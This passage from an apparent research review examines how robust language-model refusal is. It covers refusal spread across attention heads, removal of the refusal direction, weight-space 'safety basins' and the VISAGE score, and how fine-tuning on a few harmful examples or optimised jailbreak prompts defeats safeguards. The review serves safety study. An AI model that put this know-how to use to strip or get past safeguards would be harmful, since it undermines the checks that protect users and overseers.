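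After this training, the models stayed safe with many more attention heads turned off. Across four types of attack prompt, the rate of harmful answers fell from 38–100% to 0–21%. The false refusal rate on a difficult set of harmless prompts changed by less than three percentage points on every model, so the models didn't simply become more cautious.

This is the best evidence that spreading refusal across more heads can protect against changes to the prompt, but the main comparison is with the original models. A fair control would train on the same responses with every head active, to separate the effect of spreading refusal from the effect of more refusal training. Huang and colleagues also argue that existing attacks exploit the concentration of refusal in a few heads, because attack prompts produce weaker signals in the most important heads. This evidence is weaker because they ranked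 heads by how strongly their output points along the refusal direction. A prompt that the model doesn't refuse should produce a weaker signal along that direction whether refusal comes from eight heads or 800.

A simple calculation shows why spreading refusal might or might not help. Suppose $k$ components contribute equally to a refusal score that is 3 above the threshold. Rewording shifts each component's contribution at random, and the shifts of any two components have correlation $c$. If the shift in the total has a variance of 1 when all the components move together, its variance in general is

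$$c + \frac{1-c}{k}$$

Adding components makes refusal hold across more rewordings to the extent that the components respond to different signs of harm. With one component, refusal fails for about 0.13% of rewordings. With 25 components and a correlation of 0.5 between them, it fails for about 0.002%. But if the correlation is 0.9, because the components mostly react to the same features of the prompt, the failure rate only falls to 0.08%.

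Switching off random heads during training enables the remaining heads to produce a refusal without the others, but it doesn't guarantee that they respond to different features of the prompt. Varied refusal openings may have the same problem, since a model could start refusals in 16 ways that all depend on one suspicious word.

The link with concentration is better supported in tests that remove a direction. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model and two with further training under disruptive noise, one with noise in the input embeddings and the other with noise in the activations of an early layer. The table shows how much of the variation between harmful and harmless activations lay along the leading direction, and how many of 520 harmful prompts each version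 still refused after its own refusal direction was removed.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Share along the leading direction | Still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the embeddings | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Ordinary chat model | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Noise in the activations | 54% | 16.9% |

The stable rank is 1 divided by the share, so it falls from about 2.3 in the first row to 1.9 in the last. Labunets's account predicts this order, although the last two refusal rates are too close to rank with confidence. Abbas and colleagues did not test attack prompts. The activation-noise method is meant to make models more robust to unexpected attacks, so it may have made refusal harder to bypass with a prompt without making it harder to remove by intervening on the model's internals.

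A prompt's position along a refusal-related direction may predict failures better than the number of components that produce that position. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the attack text fixed and varied only surrounding context unrelated to safety. Across these contexts, the average position of 50 requests along a learned direction had a correlation of 0.94 with attack success. This fits the margin model of refusal, although the correlation is partly built in because the direction came from a classifier trained to tell successful attacks from failed ones.

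Labunets's chemistry experiment could be used to test directly whether versions with higher stable rank also have broader refusal basins. The versions share the same questions, differ mainly in their refusal openings, and refuse at similar rates when compared. The test would count each version's refusals over a pool of paraphrases of those questions.

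## Safety basins in the space of model weights

Removing a direction or a group of neurons shows how refusal responds to targeted damage. Another test changes every weight at random and treats the possible weights as a landscape. Each point in the landscape is a complete model, and its height is how often that model gives harmful answers. A safety basin is a low region of this landscape, where the models are safe.

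### Random changes of growing size

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They drew a random direction $d$ and added a multiple of it to the weights, scaled separately for each layer $i$:

$$\theta_i + \alpha\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

$\theta_i$ is the vector of weights in layer $i$, so $\alpha = 0.1$ changes each layer's weights by 10% of that vector's length. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ in 20 steps. At each step they gave the altered model 80 harmful prompts and searched its answers for refusal phrases.

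All four models stayed about as safe as the originals when the changes to their weights were small. Once the changes passed a certain size, safety collapsed almost immediately. Peng and colleagues compare the drop to a step function, but they measured safety at points about 0.05 apart, so any drop narrower than that would look like a step.

The attack success rate is an average over 80 prompts, so a sudden jump means the model stops refusing nearly all of them at about the same distance. With Heverin's rewordings, by contrast, escapes clustered on a minority of prompts. Random changes to the weights presumably damage something that most refusals share.

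Peng and colleagues also tested Llama 2's capability with multiple-choice questions about algebra, history and foreign policy, and describe its performance as highest at the original weights and declining gradually from there. But the algebra score also peaked at $\alpha = 0.2$, and the foreign policy score was slightly better at 0.15 than at 0. The algebra set has only 100 questions, so chance could easily produce a peak. The contrast between a sharp drop in safety and a gradual decline in capability is based on one random direction in one model.

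### When broken models count as harmful

At $\alpha = \pm 0.5$, Llama 2 produced strings of unconnected words. These contained no refusal phrase, so the keyword search counted them as successful attacks. When the pretrained version of Llama 2 received prompts in the chat format, it sometimes repeated the system prompt, which the search wrongly counted as a refusal.

Part of the basin's edge could therefore be the point where the model stops producing coherent language. Peng and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Llama 2's text stayed fluent, as measured by perplexity, until $\alpha$ passed about 0.4 in either direction, including at values where attack success was already high. They also found a similar basin when they used the safety model Llama Guard 2 instead of the keyword search.

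Their sample answers suggest that a random change to the weights doesn't always remove safety before capability. At $\alpha = -0.25$, the model solved a simple sum correctly but complied with a request about computer viruses. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it refused the same request but claimed that the sum lacked the necessary information. The evidence is only a single answer to each prompt at each setting.

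It would be better to sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers and nonsense. The share of harmful answers should then rise at the edge of the basin and fall again farther out, where the model is no longer useful for anything.

### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarise a basin with a score called VISAGE. For changes along one direction, it is

$$\text{VISAGE} = E\left[100 - S(\alpha)\right], \qquad S(\alpha) < 100$$

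where $S(\alpha)$ is the attack success rate in percent and $\alpha$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. They average the score over three random directions, having found that eight gave nearly the same result. A higher score is supposed to mean a safer neighbourhood.

The condition on the right excludes every altered model that answers all the prompts. This removes completely broken models, but it also makes the score a poor measure of the basin's width. Suppose one model refuses everything up to $\alpha = 0.4$ in both directions, another does so only up to 0.1, and neither refuses anything beyond those limits. Averaged over the whole range, they would score 80 and 20, but with the condition, both score 100.

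The published scores suggest that leaving broken models out of VISAGE affects the result in practice. Llama 2 stops producing fluent text at perturbations beyond 0.4, which make up a fifth of the range. A score that included those broken models could hardly exceed 80, but the published score is 85.3. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and propose separate measures of width.

Later work has used the score more loosely. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes it as a measure of the basin's volume. The paper improves the score by averaging over 100 directions, but it adjusts the range of changes for each model, which makes scores hard to compare between models. *AsFT* (2025) instead gives the basin a measurable width by defining it as the set of random changes, up to a maximum size, that keep attack success below a threshold.

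VISAGE also depends on the system prompt.

| Model | Default system prompt | No system prompt | Llama 2's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, improves safety in every model. But in their own results, Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3 scored worse with that prompt than with the default one. The first Mistral model's score fell by 53 points when they removed its system prompt, so a safety basin isn't a property of the weights alone.

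### Whether VISAGE predicts the effect of fine-tuning

The score is meant to measure, before any fine-tuning, how easily fine-tuning will break a model's safety. Peng and colleagues checked this by training two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples and then testing them on 520 harmful prompts.

| | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | 85.3 | 73.3 |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
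| After 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| After 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| After 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer after fine-tuning. But with only two models, the score had an even chance of predicting the order by luck, and the attack success rates before fine-tuning already gave the same order. Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to destroy most of the safety of both models.

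The remaining gap of one to four points may not be reliable either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that safety results often varied substantially with the random seed, the sampling temperature and the number of passes through the data. A convincing test of VISAGE would need perhaps a dozen models, each fine-tuned several times with different seeds.

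Geometry gives another reason for doubt. Peng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning moves the weights within very few dimensions, and that a random direction is almost at right angles to all of them. VISAGE therefore samples directions that fine-tuning hardly ever takes. To show Llama 2 leaving its basin, they had to plot the plane containing the fine-tuned models. Training on 100 harmful examples took the model out of the basin within five passes through the data. Adding 100 safe examples kept it inside, even after ten passes.

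### Larger models and worst-case directions

In contrast to the earlier work, *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that capabilities also have basins, within which performance is nearly constant and outside which it collapses. Pretraining creates a wide basin for basic capabilities such as language. Later training creates smaller basins inside it for specific capabilities, including safety, mathematics and coding.

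Nested basins would explain why one altered Llama 2 could still do arithmetic but complied with the virus request. It had left the safety basin but not the basic one. At $\alpha = \pm 0.5$, the model had left both.

Chen and colleagues studied models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that the basins grow with model size. Peng and colleagues had earlier found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. The published version of Chen's study, *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, adds that the loss landscape is consistently sharp in the worst-case direction, the one that damages performance fastest. Fine-tuning on harmful data moves the weights in nearly that direction.

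A weight change that undoes refusal can be much smaller than a random one that leaves it intact. Qi and colleagues made a Llama 2 chat model answer most harmful requests with six training steps. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a common choice, each step moves a weight by at most about 0.00002. Such a model's weights are typically around 0.02 in size, so by this rough estimate six steps change them by no more than about 0.6%. In the random direction described above, the model still refused the virus request after a 25% change.

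Chen and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning should preserve earlier capabilities as long as it keeps the weights within the basin. This is reasonable to expect for most directions, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because training on harmless data sometimes weakens refusal. Such training must sometimes move the weights in a steep direction by accident.

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) emphasises fragility instead. It reports that noise in the weights or activations can easily weaken safety, and so can quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. This is compatible with a safety basin, because a model in a flat region with a steep edge looks robust under small noise and fragile under larger noise.

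Their remedy is to widen the flat region with a few extra training steps. Each step measures the loss with a random change added to selected layers and again with the same change subtracted, then moves the weights towards the version with the lower loss. This lowers the average loss over a neighbourhood of the weights instead of the loss at one point. They prove that one such step can narrow the gap between the loss with random changes and the loss without them. The gap can also narrow because the unaltered model gets worse, so a tester should check both losses.

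### Wide basins in weights and in prompts

Most of Heverin's rewordings left refusal intact, and so do moderate random changes to the weights. But a small, chosen change to either the prompt or the weights can break refusal when a much larger random one doesn't. Biroli, for example, found a direction in the prompt's embeddings along which refusal is sensitive to noise.

Refusal probability depends on both the prompt $x$ and the weights $\theta$, so we can write it as $f(x, \theta)$. Measuring how it changes across prompts, with the model fixed, is a different experiment from measuring how it changes across weights, with the prompts fixed.

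A model could do well on one walk and badly on the other. For example, a model might refuse only when a prompt contains a word from a fixed list, with the list stored in many separate parts of the network. Random changes to the weights would rarely affect its refusals, but replacing a listed word with a synonym would avoid a refusal. Another model might detect harmful requests in any wording, but its refusals might depend on a few easily disturbed weights. It would have a broad refusal basin and a narrow safety basin.

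Chen and colleagues do prove a connection. They show that a basin's size limits the damage that any fine-tuning can do, and that it also guarantees some robustness to changes in the input. The reason is easiest to see in a single layer that multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Adding $\delta$ to the input has the same effect as leaving the input alone and adding

$$\frac{W\delta x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

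to the weights. A layer whose output barely moved under any small change to $W$ would therefore also tolerate small changes to $x$.

The word "any" is a problem because a basin measured with random changes is weak evidence about a specific change like this one. Suppose 99% of randomly altered copies of a model refuse a prompt, and the noise in each weight has standard deviation $s$. The usual bound for Gaussian noise guarantees that at least half of the copies will still refuse if we move the centre of the noise by up to $2.33s$. With 7 billion weights, the noise itself is typically about $84{,}000s$ long. If $s$ is 20% of the size of a typical weight, the six training steps above could move the model by up to $2{,}500s$, far beyond the guaranteed distance. A paraphrase is also a large change by this standard, because it replaces many of the prompt's embeddings.

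Model size provides some evidence that a model can have a wide safety basin without refusing across a broad range of prompts. If wider basins meant broader refusal, larger models should resist attacks better. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that the success rate of one attack that optimises text against the model rose from 33.4% at 1.5 billion weights to 55.3% at 32 billion. But this text is chosen to get past the model's refusal, so the result doesn't show how the larger model would respond to ordinary rewording.

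Peng and colleagues ran one small experiment that changed both the prompts and the weights. They tested six prompts that other researchers had optimised to defeat Llama 2's safeguards, four of which worked on the original weights. Some slightly altered copies of the model were significantly safer against these prompts. The attacks seem to depend on the exact weights, so here the harmful answers occupied a narrow region of weight space. Altering the weights before each answer might therefore block such prompts, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could optimise a prompt against many altered copies at once.

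No published study appears to have mapped refusal over both weights and prompts for the same models. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions and then adjusted the weights to restore safety. On Qwen2.5 7B, the method reduced the rate of harmful answers to 1.5%, and the paper reports that it also made safety more robust to changes in the weights. The study also tested the models with the opening of a harmful answer already supplied, but that measures token depth, not the breadth of refusal across prompts.

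A joint study of paraphrases and weight changes could use existing methods. Testing 50 harmful requests, with 20 paraphrases of each, on 100 altered copies of a model (ten random directions at ten sizes) would take 100,000 answers, one per combination. Researchers could then check whether the paraphrases with the lowest refusal probability on the original model are also the first to get harmful answers as the weights change. If they are, the same margin probably protects refusal against both rewording and weight changes. If the order is unrelated, knowing that a model has a wide safety basin wouldn't help predict which rewordings it will refuse.
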